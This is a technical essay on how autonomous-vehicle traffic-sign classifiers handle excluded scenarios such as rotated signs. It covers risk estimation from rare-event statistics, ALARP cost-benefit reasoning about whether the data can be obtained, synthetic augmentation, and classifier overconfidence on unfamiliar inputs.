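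*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) reviewed earlier work and found coverage criteria that gave test sets of manageable size, but hardly any evaluation of how well those criteria find faults. A pairwise set is a reasonable minimum, and designers should add the three-way combinations that experts fear most.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

Another sign-reading system makes a useful comparison because its designers set limits on their conditions and did not build a table of levels. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical Runway Sign Classifier, which finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera while an aircraft taxis. Its requirements include these limits:

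| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Lighting and visibility | Normal lighting, clear visibility |
| Distance to the sign | Less than 75 metres |
| Direction of the sign from the aircraft | Up to 20 degrees to the left or right |
| Height of the sign in the image | 10 to 30 pixels, in an image of 128 × 128 |
| Rotation of the sign in its own plane | No requirement |
| Tilt of the camera | No requirement |

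The 20-degree limit applies to where the sign stands, not to its rotation, so a sign straight ahead could be upside down and still comply. Dmitriev and colleagues don't explain why they left rotation out, and they say the numbers in the system-level requirements were "selected arbitrarily". That is reasonable in a paper about certification procedures, but it means nobody should copy the limits.

The limits also do not match well. If a sign is one metre high and the square image covers exactly 20 degrees on each side, the sign shrinks below 10 pixels beyond about 18 metres. The whole system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the requirement on the neural network would cover only the last 18 metres. Engineers can therefore create an exclusion unintentionally when they translate a limit from metres into pixels.

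The team generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator, randomly varying the camera's sideways offset, distance and heading, and selected 500 of them for training and testing. They did not mention varying the camera's tilt. They also took about 50 real images from videos of taxiing aircraft, enough for at least one per requirement. On the combined test images, the network correctly detected over 99% of the signs.

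Dmitriev and colleagues also tested abnormal conditions derived from the requirements. Since one requirement specifies clear visibility, they added images with poor visibility and accepted either a correct detection or no detection. No requirement mentions rotation, so this method produced no rotated signs, and their example excludes rotation without saying so. They do not argue that a taxiing aircraft stays nearly level and that airport staff quickly straighten a damaged sign, though this argument might well justify the exclusion.

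## Excluded because it is rare

The obvious defence for leaving out rotated signs is that they hardly ever occur. That may well be true, but it is a claim about frequency, and a safety case has to show that the risk is low. The two are connected by a simple product:

risk = exposure rate × probability of failure given exposure × probability of harm given failure

The exposure rate is how often the vehicle meets the scenario, for example per million miles. A rare scenario has a low exposure rate, but its risk can still be too high if the other two factors are large.

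### Stop signs and wildlife warnings

The table shows an example calculation of the product for two kinds of sign rotated more than 20 degrees in their own plane. All the inputs are assumed values, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Rotated stop sign | Rotated wildlife warning |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of this kind passed per million miles (assumed) | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of those passages in which the sign is rotated (assumed) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
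| **Exposure rate: rotated signs passed per million miles** | 6 | 15 |
| Probability that the classifier misses the sign for the whole approach (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a miss leads to an injury (assumed) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| **Risk: injuries per million miles** | 0.03 | 0.000075 |

The vehicle encounters rotated wildlife warnings more than twice as often as rotated stop signs, yet the rotated stop sign carries 400 times the risk. A vehicle that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. A missed wildlife warning matters only if an animal is on the road and the vehicle also fails to detect it.

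The classifier could also mistake a rotated sign for a different one. A triangular wildlife warning rotated by a sixth of a turn has the same outline as a give-way sign. Suppose the classifier reports "give way" in one of every 20 passages of a rotated warning, and needless braking causes an injury once in 1,000 times. At 15 passages per million miles, this adds 15 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00075 injuries per million miles, ten times the risk from missing the warning. Designers therefore need to calculate the risk of each kind of failure separately.

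Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the limit the designers set. Hawkins gives no figure for the tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Under the table's assumptions, rotation causes three missed stop signs per million miles. That would be 0.3% of a limit of one miss per 1,000 miles, but rotation alone would cause three times as many misses as a limit of one per million miles allows.

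Estimating the second factor requires test results, and a team that has no pictures of rotated signs should assume that the classifier always fails on them. The third depends on the road layout and on what other information the vehicle has, such as whether its map shows the junction. Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated, which is doubtful here. Vehicles that leave the road or cut corners can hit signs and rotate them, so a rotated stop sign probably stands at a more dangerous junction than the average stop sign.

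### What evidence of rarity looks like

A scenario's absence from the training images is poor evidence that it is rare on the road, because common things can be missing too. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of high-visibility vests, which will be missing if the developers avoided construction zones while collecting data.

Measurements of real signs are better evidence. In *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*, Domen Tabernik and Danijel Skočaj measured the rotation of signs in the DFG dataset, which has 13,239 labelled signs in 6,957 images from Slovenian roads. They estimated each sign's rotation about three axes by comparing its outline with a flat template for its class, then fitted a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the angles for each axis. The paper plots the histograms with the fitted curves but gives no number for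 their spread in the text.

Tabernik and Skočaj wanted these curves for making realistic synthetic training pictures, and several features of the work limit its use as evidence of rarity:

- The angles are relative to the camera, so they combine the sign's own rotation with the tilt of the vehicle and the direction of view.
- The company photographed signs in the daytime and avoided rain, snowfall and fog, so the images may under-represent signs that a storm had just turned.
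- The researchers dropped classes with fewer than 20 usable examples and classes whose signs looked too different from one another.
- Some images show the same physical sign, so the dataset has fewer than 13,239 independent signs.

The bell curve also describes the many signs that are slightly crooked, and may be badly wrong about the few that have come loose. Suppose the standard deviation for rotation in a sign's own plane were 5 degrees. The curve would then put about 6 signs in 100,000 beyond 20 degrees and practically none at 90 degrees. But a plate that has lost a bolt can easily swing through 90 degrees, and how often bolts fail can't be inferred from small mounting errors. Tabernik and Skočaj doubled the measured variance when they generated their synthetic signs, to get more of the larger distortions. This is sensible for training, but it does not make the curve a better estimate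 of how many signs have come loose.

*Traffic Sign Orientation Estimation from Images Using Deep Learning*, by Chiş, Loghin and colleagues, measured how far signs in Detroit were turned to the left or right, and found that 78.47% were within 30 degrees of facing the camera. The other 21.53% is not the rate of twisted signs, because the researchers deliberately selected pictures with a wide range of angles, and a correctly mounted sign for a side road also faces away from the camera.

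Maintenance records can supply a rate if they include the dates of damage and repair. The share of signs that are rotated at any moment is roughly the share knocked round each year multiplied by the fraction of a year that each stays rotated. If one sign in 1,000 is knocked round each year and repairs take 30 days (both assumed), that share is about 0.00008. If repairs take four months, it is about 0.00033. The records leave out any sign that nobody reported.

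### The rule of three

A team can also estimate how often signs are rotated by inspecting a sample. If it checks n signs and finds none rotated, the true rate might still be above zero, but a short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

1. Let p be the true share of rotated signs. The chance that one randomly chosen sign is not rotated is 1 − p.
2. If the signs are independent, the chance of finding no rotated sign among n is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ.
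3. Find the value of p for which this chance is 5%. For large n, it is very close to 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a survey of n signs would have less than a 5% chance of finding no rotated ones. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 signs, the limit is 0.0003, the share assumed in the table above. To lower it to one in a million, the team would have to check three million signs without finding a rotated one.

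Doctors also use the rule of three for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give it for samples of more than 30 patients and recommend that surgeons keep it in mind when somebody reports a complication rate of zero. Safety engineers apply it to miles driven. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, calculate that to show with 95% confidence that deaths are at least 85 million miles apart on average, a vehicle must drive three times that distance, 255 million miles, without a death.

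Their figures also show how the calculation changes if the survey does find something. One death raises the required distance to 403 million miles and two raise it to 535 million, about 4.7 and 6.3 times the target. Similarly, one rotated sign among 10,000 would raise the upper limit from 0.0003 to about 0.00047. A single find doesn't rule out a claim of rarity, but the team must count that sign even if somebody has since straightened it.

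The rule also depends on the surveyors noticing every rotated sign in the sample. If they miss half of them, the limit doubles. This is a serious problem for a team that collects the sample with its own sign detector, because a detector trained without rotated signs may miss them, and the team would then report that there were none.

### Counting passages instead of signs

Even if the share of rotated signs is correct, the exposure rate based on it can be wrong, because vehicles pass some signs more often than others. Suppose each of a fleet's 100 vehicles passes the same rotated stop sign twice a day, once leaving the depot and once returning. In 30 days, the fleet passes that sign 100 × 2 × 30 = 6,000 times.

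If there are 10,000 stop signs in the area and only this one is twisted, the share of twisted signs is 0.0001. But if we assume that each vehicle passes 200 stop signs a day, two of those passages are of the twisted sign, a share of 0.01. The survey's figure is correct for signs, but using it in the risk product would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

Counting twisted signs can also overstate the exposure, because a sign on a road that the fleet never uses adds nothing to it. The designers need to weight the count by the fleet's own routes and revise it when the fleet grows or moves. When an operator goes from 100 vehicles to 1,000, the number of signs in the city stays about the same, but encounters with each twisted sign may go up tenfold.

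A survey of signposts also leaves out signs that people carry. Koopman mentions the hand-held stop paddles used around schools. When someone holds a paddle loosely at their side, it may be upside down, and drivers should disregard it. A vehicle that passes a school every afternoon could regularly encounter rotated stop signs, even if every post on its route is straight. The dangerous mistake may then be to stop suddenly for a sign that does not apply.

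### When many signs turn at once

The rule of three requires independent observations, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Signs often don't meet this condition, because a storm can turn dozens in one district, and a lorry that hits a gantry or a row of posts can turn several at once. Ten thousand signs photographed in a calm month support a claim only about calm months, since the team may not have sampled a single storm.

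To correct roughly for samples that come in groups, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of signs in each group and ρ measures how similar signs in the same group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all the same). Suppose the 10,000 signs come from 100 districts, with 100 signs in each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then 10.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 917 independent signs, and the upper limit rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0033. If a storm turned either all the signs in a district or none of them, ρ would be 1, the sample would be equivalent to 100 independent signs, and the limit would be 0.03.

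Koopman, Kane and Black raise the same objection to treating rare events across a fleet as independent. Their examples include blizzards, floods and unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween. They add that correlated events undermine the common fallback argument that losses will be small because the developers will fix a fault soon after it first appears. This argument has some force for the single sign near the depot. If the operator learns of the sign on the first day and tells every vehicle to stop there, the fleet will have encountered it unprepared only 200 times. If a storm turns 50 such signs, the same one-day delay would mean 10,000 encounters.

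A storm can also increase the other factors in the risk product. Rain makes the sign harder to read, and traffic lights may be out at the next junction. Koopman argues that operators of driverless taxis need enough remote staff to handle many vehicles getting into difficulty at once, as in a power cut. With too few staff, a failure that would be harmless on an ordinary day is more likely to cause harm.

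### The heavy tail

The objections so far concern how to measure one rare scenario. Koopman's best-known argument is that there may be so many rare scenarios that their total risk is large even though the risk from each is negligible. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Nobody would put that on a list of conditions, and one could invent many similar examples.

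In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Seen during the test | All kinds, about 10 times each | About 1% of the kinds |
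| After fixing everything seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the developers fix about 1,000 faults and the vehicle is hardly any safer. If they had instead considered the 100,000 surprises one at a time, they could have excluded each as too rare to matter and left all of the original risk in place. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to justify an exclusion, and a safety case must also account for the combined risk of all the exclusions.

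The numbers are invented, and Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". How heavy the tail is on real roads remains an empirical question. The argument is also a weak basis for demanding training data on twisted signs, because if there really are 100,000 equally rare surprises, adding pictures of one of them removes only a 100,000th of the risk. Koopman concludes instead, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that vehicles need to cope with novelty and detect when something has surprised them. That would help with both twisted signs and disco balls. Training on twisted signs in particular is justified only if they are more frequent or more dangerous than the average surprise, as twisted stop signs may well be.

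Adding up the rule-of-three limits for several rare scenarios can overstate their combined frequency. Suppose a survey of 10,000 signs finds none of ten named variations. The limit for each is 0.0003, so the ten limits add up to 0.003. But the team can also treat "any of the ten" as a single event, and because the survey found no cases of it, the limit for all ten together is 0.0003. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining separate limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. The paper also cautions against using the rule to compare risks. For example, one exclusion can look ten times as risky as another only because the team surveyed a tenth as many signs.

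### Ranking by severity and surveying the route

Designers can partly address this by requiring stronger evidence of rarity where a miss could do more harm. They might accept a rough estimate for wildlife warnings, where a miss rarely hurts anyone, but insist on a proper survey for stop and no-entry signs. This also makes the heavy tail more manageable, because the team can concentrate on the rare scenarios that could kill someone.

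Ranking works badly if the scale is too coarse. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023), a draft risk profile, scores each risk by adding a likelihood from 1 to 4 to an impact from 1 to 3. It rates a fallen sign as "possible" and "major", which gives 5, or high. A damaged sign is "unlikely" and "major", which gives 4, or moderate. A camera that records private details of the surroundings is "likely" and "minor", which also gives 4, so a minor breach of privacy ranks the same as a damaged stop sign that could lead to a fatal crash.

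Multiplying the scores would not help, since both risks would then score 3. A major impact counts for only three times as much as a minor one, but in the worked example a missed stop sign was 1,000 times as likely to cause an injury as a missed wildlife warning. The profile also has a single entry for all damaged signs, and its matrix gives no frequencies for words such as "unlikely". Carlton and Eshete recognise that likelihood can differ between regions and suggest separate scores for different areas of deployment. A team that adopts their method should also split the entry by type of sign and replace the likelihood words with estimated rates.

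Route surveys deal with the errors in exposure. A fleet that serves one town may pass only a few hundred stop signs, so its operator can inspect them all. The team then does not need the rule of three, because it has checked every sign instead of a sample. It knows which signs are twisted and how often its vehicles pass them. The survey goes out of date as soon as somebody hits another post, so the operator has to repeat it regularly and after every storm. With weekly surveys and immediate action, the fleet of 100 vehicles would pass a newly twisted sign near the depot at most 1,400 times before someone found it, compared with 6,000 times in 30 days.

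People will probably have to check the pictures for now. The best model that Chiş and colleagues tested was wrong by about 10 degrees on average when estimating how far a sign had turned to the left or right. Their best result on a simpler task, deciding whether a sign pointed left, right or straight at the camera, was 62% correct. With errors this large, software can't reliably spot a sign that is 15 or 20 degrees out of position, although it might still find the worst cases. A human surveyor can spot a sign hanging at an angle without much trouble and photograph it for the verification team.

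## Excluded because the data are impracticable to obtain

An engineer who calls twisted signs "impractical" to include may mean that vehicles rarely encounter them or that pictures of them are hard to get. A claim that they are rare needs evidence. How hard the pictures are to get depends on the team's methods and budget and has no bearing on the risk.

The rarity of a scenario does not determine whether data on it are impracticable to obtain. People confuse the two because a camera car takes a long time to come across a rare thing by chance. A team could arrange to photograph a person carrying a disco ball in an afternoon, although the sight is very rare. Pedestrians step out in front of cars every day, but nobody can safely arrange for it to happen.

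### A child in front of a fast car

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, which may be a safety concern even though gathering data on it is "not practicable". The danger to the child makes the data hard to collect and the gap serious. They accept that a dataset may fall short of the ideal because of cost or practical difficulties, but the team must then give a clear rationale for the shortfall and record it with the results of the data checks.

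Waiting for such events to turn up in ordinary footage may not work either. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) checked JAAD, a public video dataset, against the requirements for a car that must stop at UK crossings. The videos came from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. They included children but no running pedestrians, and most people in them were far closer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide whether to stop.

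Under the AMLAS guidance, a team must do more than show that collecting real data is "not practicable". If real samples would be too dangerous or "prohibitively expensive" to gather, Hawkins and colleagues require the team to add data made from existing samples or from a stand-in for the real world, such as a simulator. They do not define "prohibitively expensive", but British safety law has a test for a very similar question.

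### Reasonably practicable

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed Mr Edwards as he walked along it. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that his widow brought the claim and the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make these roadways secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a digest of the case, an owner could escape liability only by proving that securing the roadway was not "reasonably practicable".

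Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse to act only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, enforces workplace safety law in Britain and builds its guidance on this judgment. Several of its rules carry over to data collection:

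- The presumption is that the measure goes ahead, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). A team that wants to leave out twisted signs would have to show the disproportion, and "we had no pictures" does not show it.
- A company's inability to afford a measure doesn't count.
- A measure that costs too much everywhere may still be practicable where the risk is highest. A team that can't photograph all 43 classes of sign at odd angles may still manage stop and no-entry signs.
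- A practice can be universal in an industry without being good practice. It would be no defence that other developers also train without twisted signs.

This is workplace law, and a carmaker's legal duties may come from other rules with different wording. It is still useful for examining a claim of impracticability, because the team has to write down a calculation to apply it.

### The sum for twisted stop signs

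Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the analyst divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it prevents, and may reject the measure if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE sets no single value for this factor, which starts at 1 and rises with the risk. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely for an explosion that could kill 20 people.

A hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 30,000 miles a year for five years, would cover 15 million miles. At the earlier assumed rate of 0.03 injuries per million miles from twisted stop signs, the expected number of injuries is 0.45. In its checklist, HSE values a death at £1,336,800 and a slight injury at £300, in 2003 prices. If 2% of the injuries are fatal, 8% permanently incapacitating, 30% serious and 60% slight (also assumed), the average value is about £50,000 per injury, so the whole risk is valued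 at about £22,500.

The costs and the shares of risk removed in this table are assumptions too.

| Way of getting the pictures | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Value of harm prevented | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate existing pictures of stop signs | £500 | 50% | £11,250 | 0.04 |
| Put up stop signs at odd angles on a test track and photograph them | £15,000 | 80% | £18,000 | 0.83 |
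| Drive until the camera has passed 200 twisted stop signs, at £1 a mile | £33.3 million | 90% | £20,250 | about 1,650 |

At the assumed rate of six twisted stop signs per million miles, passing 200 of them would take 33.3 million miles of driving, and the cost would be grossly disproportionate. A team that considered only driving would conclude in good faith, but wrongly, that the data were impracticable to obtain. The test applies to each of the three ways of getting the pictures, and the other two easily meet it.

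The team also can't choose the £500 method just because it is the cheapest. HSE expects it to choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. Here that means the test track, probably with the rotated pictures as well.

The result depends heavily on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 vehicles, the pictures cost the same but prevent 100 times as much harm, so the figure for driving falls from about 1,650 to about 16. This is still above the threshold of 10, but HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the threshold by less than that is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. The same data can therefore be impracticable for a small operator to obtain but arguably practicable for a large manufacturer, which exposes far more people to the risk.

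Even a figure of 1,650 would only justify not driving around to collect pictures of twisted signs. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as justification for an intolerable risk. If twisted signs make the vehicle too dangerous and no one can get the pictures, the designers have to reduce the risk another way or keep the vehicle off roads with such signs.

### Rotating the picture instead of the sign

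Substitute data can take little effort to produce, as with the chest X-ray classifier that Hawkins and colleagues describe. If its developers rotate every image in one-degree steps, up to 15 degrees each way, they get 30 extra samples from each original. Where a label marks a position in the image, they have to rotate the position too.

A program can likewise rotate sign pictures while the model trains, with no extra photography and almost no labelling. Developers already do this. For example, the training data in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) included signs rotated left and right, spread roughly evenly over the classes so that no class would lack them. A team that has never tried this can't justify leaving out rotated signs by claiming that the data are impracticable to obtain, though it may have other reasons.

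The traffic-sign component is more complicated because it has two learned steps, a detector and a classifier. For the classifier, the program can rotate the contents of the bounding box and fill the empty corners this leaves. The detector works on the whole frame, and rotating the whole frame would only imitate a loose camera. To rotate only the sign, the program has to cut it out, rotate it, repair the hole and paste it back. This takes more work than the X-ray case but far less than a trip to a test track.

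### What a rotated picture leaves out

A sceptical engineer could object that rotating a picture of a sign does not reproduce how a damaged sign looks. A lorry that hits a post may bend it, tip the sign backwards and turn it away from the road at once, whereas the program changes one angle. If the post leans far enough, the background behind the sign changes from sky to hedge. Daylight still comes from above, so the upper edge of a real twisted sign stays brighter, but in the rotated copy the bright edge moves round with the sign. Pasting also leaves edges around the sign, and *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network can learn to rely on them. The paper also notes that signs without dirt or wear make the task too easy.

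The team has to find out whether these differences matter. For simulated data, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify the gaps between the simulation and the world, and to demonstrate that they are "not material" to safety. A few real photographs of twisted signs would answer much of this question. If the model trained on rotated copies recognises them, the missing shadows and bent posts probably don't matter much. If it fails, the team knows it needs better pictures, but that doesn't justify leaving twisted signs out of the training data.

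The other objection is that rotation could make it harder to distinguish classes that differ only in orientation, such as keep right and keep left. Developers take this risk seriously. Sielemann and colleagues switched off the random mirroring they had used in earlier work on vehicles. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, did the same because mirroring would "manufacture exact mislabels" for the three mirrored pairs among their classes. The data for *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) contain about 293,000 augmented samples, all made by changes that preserve the sign's category.

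None of this justifies leaving out rotated stop signs, which remain stop signs at any angle. The team can set a separate rotation limit for each class. A keep-right arrow that points diagonally down has to turn about 45 degrees before it points straight down, halfway to keep left. A limit of 20 degrees would therefore leave a good margin for that sign, while stop signs could be rotated to any angle. The team can also use the internal test data to measure any loss of accuracy on upright signs.

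### How well synthetic signs transfer to real ones

In experiments from around 2024, Sielemann and colleagues tested how well a classifier performs with no real photographs of signs in its training set. Their dataset, Synset Signset Germany, has 105,500 computer-generated images, 500 for each of 211 German signs. A generative network, trained on just over 200 worn signs, added dirt and damage to clean designs. A rendering program then placed each sign in a scene and simulated the light and the camera's flaws.

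For the comparison, they used the 43 classes that also appear in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard collection of real photographs. They trained separate ConvNeXt-Small networks on GTSRB, on their own images and on CATERED, an older synthetic collection made with the CARLA driving simulator.

| Training data | Correct on other images from the same collection | Correct on real signs (GTSRB) | Errors per 1,000 real signs |
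|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (real) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Synset Signset Germany | 99.5% | 98.3% | 17 |
| CATERED | 86.1% | 76.4% | 236 |

The paper's text puts the gap between real and synthetic training at 1.2 percentage points, but the figures in its table differ by 1.6. Either gap is impressively small for a model that never trained on a real sign, and the contrast with CATERED shows how much the quality of the simulation matters. The error counts are less reassuring, because the model trained on synthetic images made about 17 times as many errors as the one trained on real photographs.

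In the same table, the Signset model made about 5 errors per 1,000 synthetic images and 17 per 1,000 real ones. A team that trained and tested only on synthetic signs would have underestimated its error rate on real signs by a factor of more than three. Sielemann and colleagues accept that synthetic test data must meet considerably higher requirements than synthetic training data.

These results cover almost no rotation. The rendering program tilted the camera sideways by a random angle with a standard deviation of only 2 degrees, so the expected number of images in the whole collection tilted by more than 10 degrees is well below one. The setting would be easy to change, but until somebody changes it and tests the model on real twisted signs, the 98.3% is evidence about upright signs only.

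Li and colleagues, at Alibaba's mapping business AMAP, studied signs so rare that, in their judgement, driving further "buys very little", a problem closer to that of an excluded scenario. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace a sign in a real street photograph with a different one while keeping the original light and viewpoint. Then they trained a detector on Chinese street images in four ways: with real data only, with signs pasted in crudely, with signs pasted in and blended, and with generated signs. They tested each way with 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the real data, for a total of 16 runs.

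On 19 rare classes, adding generated signs raised the average precision to between 1.23 and 7.40 times that of real data alone. The largest gain came with 10% of the real data, where the score was still only 0.107, so the baseline must have been about 0.014. Crude pasting did just as well there, with 0.111. Generation had its clearest lead at 20%, where it scored about 1.5 times as high as the better pasting method. With all the real data, adding synthetic signs barely changed the score on 14 common classes (0.963, against 0.966 without them), so it did little or no harm to detection of those classes. The test set had only 84 examples of the rare signs, so small differences mean very little.

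The generator can also turn a sign to a chosen angle, though Li and colleagues did not test whether this helps a detector find real twisted signs. Generated pictures also need checking, because a speed-limit sign with a wrong digit is a mislabelled sample, which Li and colleagues consider worse than no sample. When the generator redrew signs in a separate test, a text-reading program found the correct text in 91.1% of cases, though it may have misread some of the rest.

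Results from motorway roadworks suggest that synthetic data work best as an addition to real data. *WorkIng* (2026) compared path-planning systems trained on real scenes, on scenes simulated in CARLA, or on both. Systems trained only on simulated scenes planned paths that were 7 to 9 metres off, and 5.5% to 7% of those paths led to a collision. Training on both cut the collision rate by 18% to 45% compared with real scenes alone, in one case from 2.14% to 1.17%.

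A team with thousands of photos of real upright stop signs and none of twisted ones falls between these cases. Its model will learn about paint, dirt and weather from real signs, but about large rotations only from images produced by a program. It will probably do better than a model trained only on simulations, but the team can't know how much better without testing it on some real twisted signs.

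### Staging the scenario and searching old footage

Real twisted signs are not hard to make. Somebody can loosen a bolt on a stop sign in a yard, turn the plate and photograph it at distances from 80 metres down to 10. A small number of such pictures may help a lot. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), detectors of industrial parts trained on 4,000 synthetic images scored about 4 to 7 points lower on real images than on synthetic ones, and adding five real images closed most of that gap. Road signs appear in far more varied surroundings than factory parts, so five would probably be too few, but dozens may be enough.

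The safety case has to justify staged pictures separately. Hawkins and colleagues discuss medical images taken outside the hospital by non-medical staff, which count as relevant only if neither the setting nor the staff's inexperience affects them. A team that photographs signs in a yard would have to show that the yard is a fair substitute for a roadside. It should use the vehicle's own camera at its normal height and vary the plates, backgrounds and light, because sixty pictures of one sign against one fence are not independent tests.

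Maintenance records may also already contain pictures of real damage, and repair crews could photograph every twisted sign before straightening it. Software can help search old footage. *AI Driven Road Maintenance Inspection* (2021) describes a system that outlines a sign's pole in an image and calculates how far it leans. The system would miss a plate that has rotated on an upright pole, so someone would still have to look for those. If the search yields only a few dozen pictures, they are best used in the verification data, because the team can easily make rotated samples for training but can't rely on synthetic ones for testing.

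Staging also reduces how much of the data in the example of the child is impracticable to obtain. A classifier works on single frames, and apart from blur, a frame taken from a parked car can look much like one taken at speed. A team can photograph children standing on a closed road, and pull a child-sized dummy across a test track in front of a fast car. The child's running movements at close range are harder to reproduce, and the team may have to simulate them. An exclusion for impracticability should cover only what the team still cannot stage or simulate, and the designers should treat its risk as high until they have evidence otherwise.

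## What happens when the classifier meets an excluded input

If a vehicle's designers left twisted signs out of the training data, the classifier still processes an image of one like any other and assigns it a class from its list. That class may be correct, but the classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is. The designers therefore have to measure how often the classifier identifies such signs correctly and decide what will protect the vehicle when it doesn't.

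### Why the classifier always gives an answer

For each picture, the network calculates one score per class, z₁ to zₙ, with n = 43 in the traffic-sign example. A function called softmax turns the scores into values between 0 and 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, which is always positive. The probabilities p₁ to pₙ always add up to exactly 1, because their numerators add up to the denominator they share. The known classes therefore take up all of the probability, leaving none for "none of these".

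Softmax also throws away useful information. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(5) and changes nothing, so the output shows only how the classes compare with each other. It can't show that the picture was a bad match for all of them. These invented scores for a classifier with three classes illustrate the problem:

| Picture | Scores (stop, no entry, 30 limit) | Softmax output |
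|---|---|---|
| Upright stop sign | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7%, 0.2%, 0.1% |
| Twisted stop sign | 1, 2.5, 0 | 17.1%, 76.6%, 6.3% |

The twisted sign matches nothing well, and its best score is far below the upright sign's 8. The classifier still reports "no entry" with 77% confidence. Weiss and Tonella (2021) point out in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that a person in this position might say "I do not know", whereas a neural network calculates a prediction for any input.

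Designers can add a 44th class for "unknown", but they need training pictures for it. The classifier will learn to recognise things that resemble those pictures, but may still put other strange objects into one of the 43 classes.

The traffic-sign component can also fail before the softmax step. If its detector draws no box around a twisted sign, the classifier never receives the picture, and the component outputs no label for that sign.

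### Twisted stop signs and signs of an unknown kind

The classifier can still label a twisted stop sign correctly because stop signs are one of its classes. A new kind of sign, like the stop-type sign that Abrecht and colleagues describe, belongs to none of its classes, so any class it picks is wrong. Rejecting the picture is the best possible result for the new sign, but it may discard a correct answer for the twisted stop sign.

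Researchers often test detectors of unfamiliar inputs by training a model on some classes and showing it pictures from others. A good result on such a test is weak evidence that the detector will flag a twisted stop sign, because the twisted sign has the same colours, lettering and outline as the signs in the training data.

Twisted signs also differ in whether more training data would help. Weiss and Tonella distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from inadequate training, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the object being classified. A twisted stop sign causes only epistemic uncertainty, since a model trained on enough of them could read it. A keep-right arrow that has turned to point straight down is ambiguous, and no number of training pictures would show which way it used to point.

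### How well networks cope with rotation

The best-known experiments on rotation are several years old, and their results vary enormously with what the researchers rotated and how they counted failures.

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects that appear in traffic, including a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered them against a plain background. They tested Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. It labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects were in ordinary positions. When the researchers chose the rotation and position at random, the median accuracy over the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. Changing one angle by 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to make the network mislabel an object it had labelled correctly.

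The 3% figure is much too pessimistic for twisted signs. Random poses include the underside of a bus and objects unusually far from the camera, whereas a sign that turns in its own plane keeps its whole face in view. The confidence results are more relevant. The typical confidence was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so low confidence was a useful warning. But the network also made many errors with a confidence of 0.7 or more, at all angles. These errors alone gave the median object 240 different wrong labels, so designers can't assume that a twisted sign will always be mistaken for the same thing.

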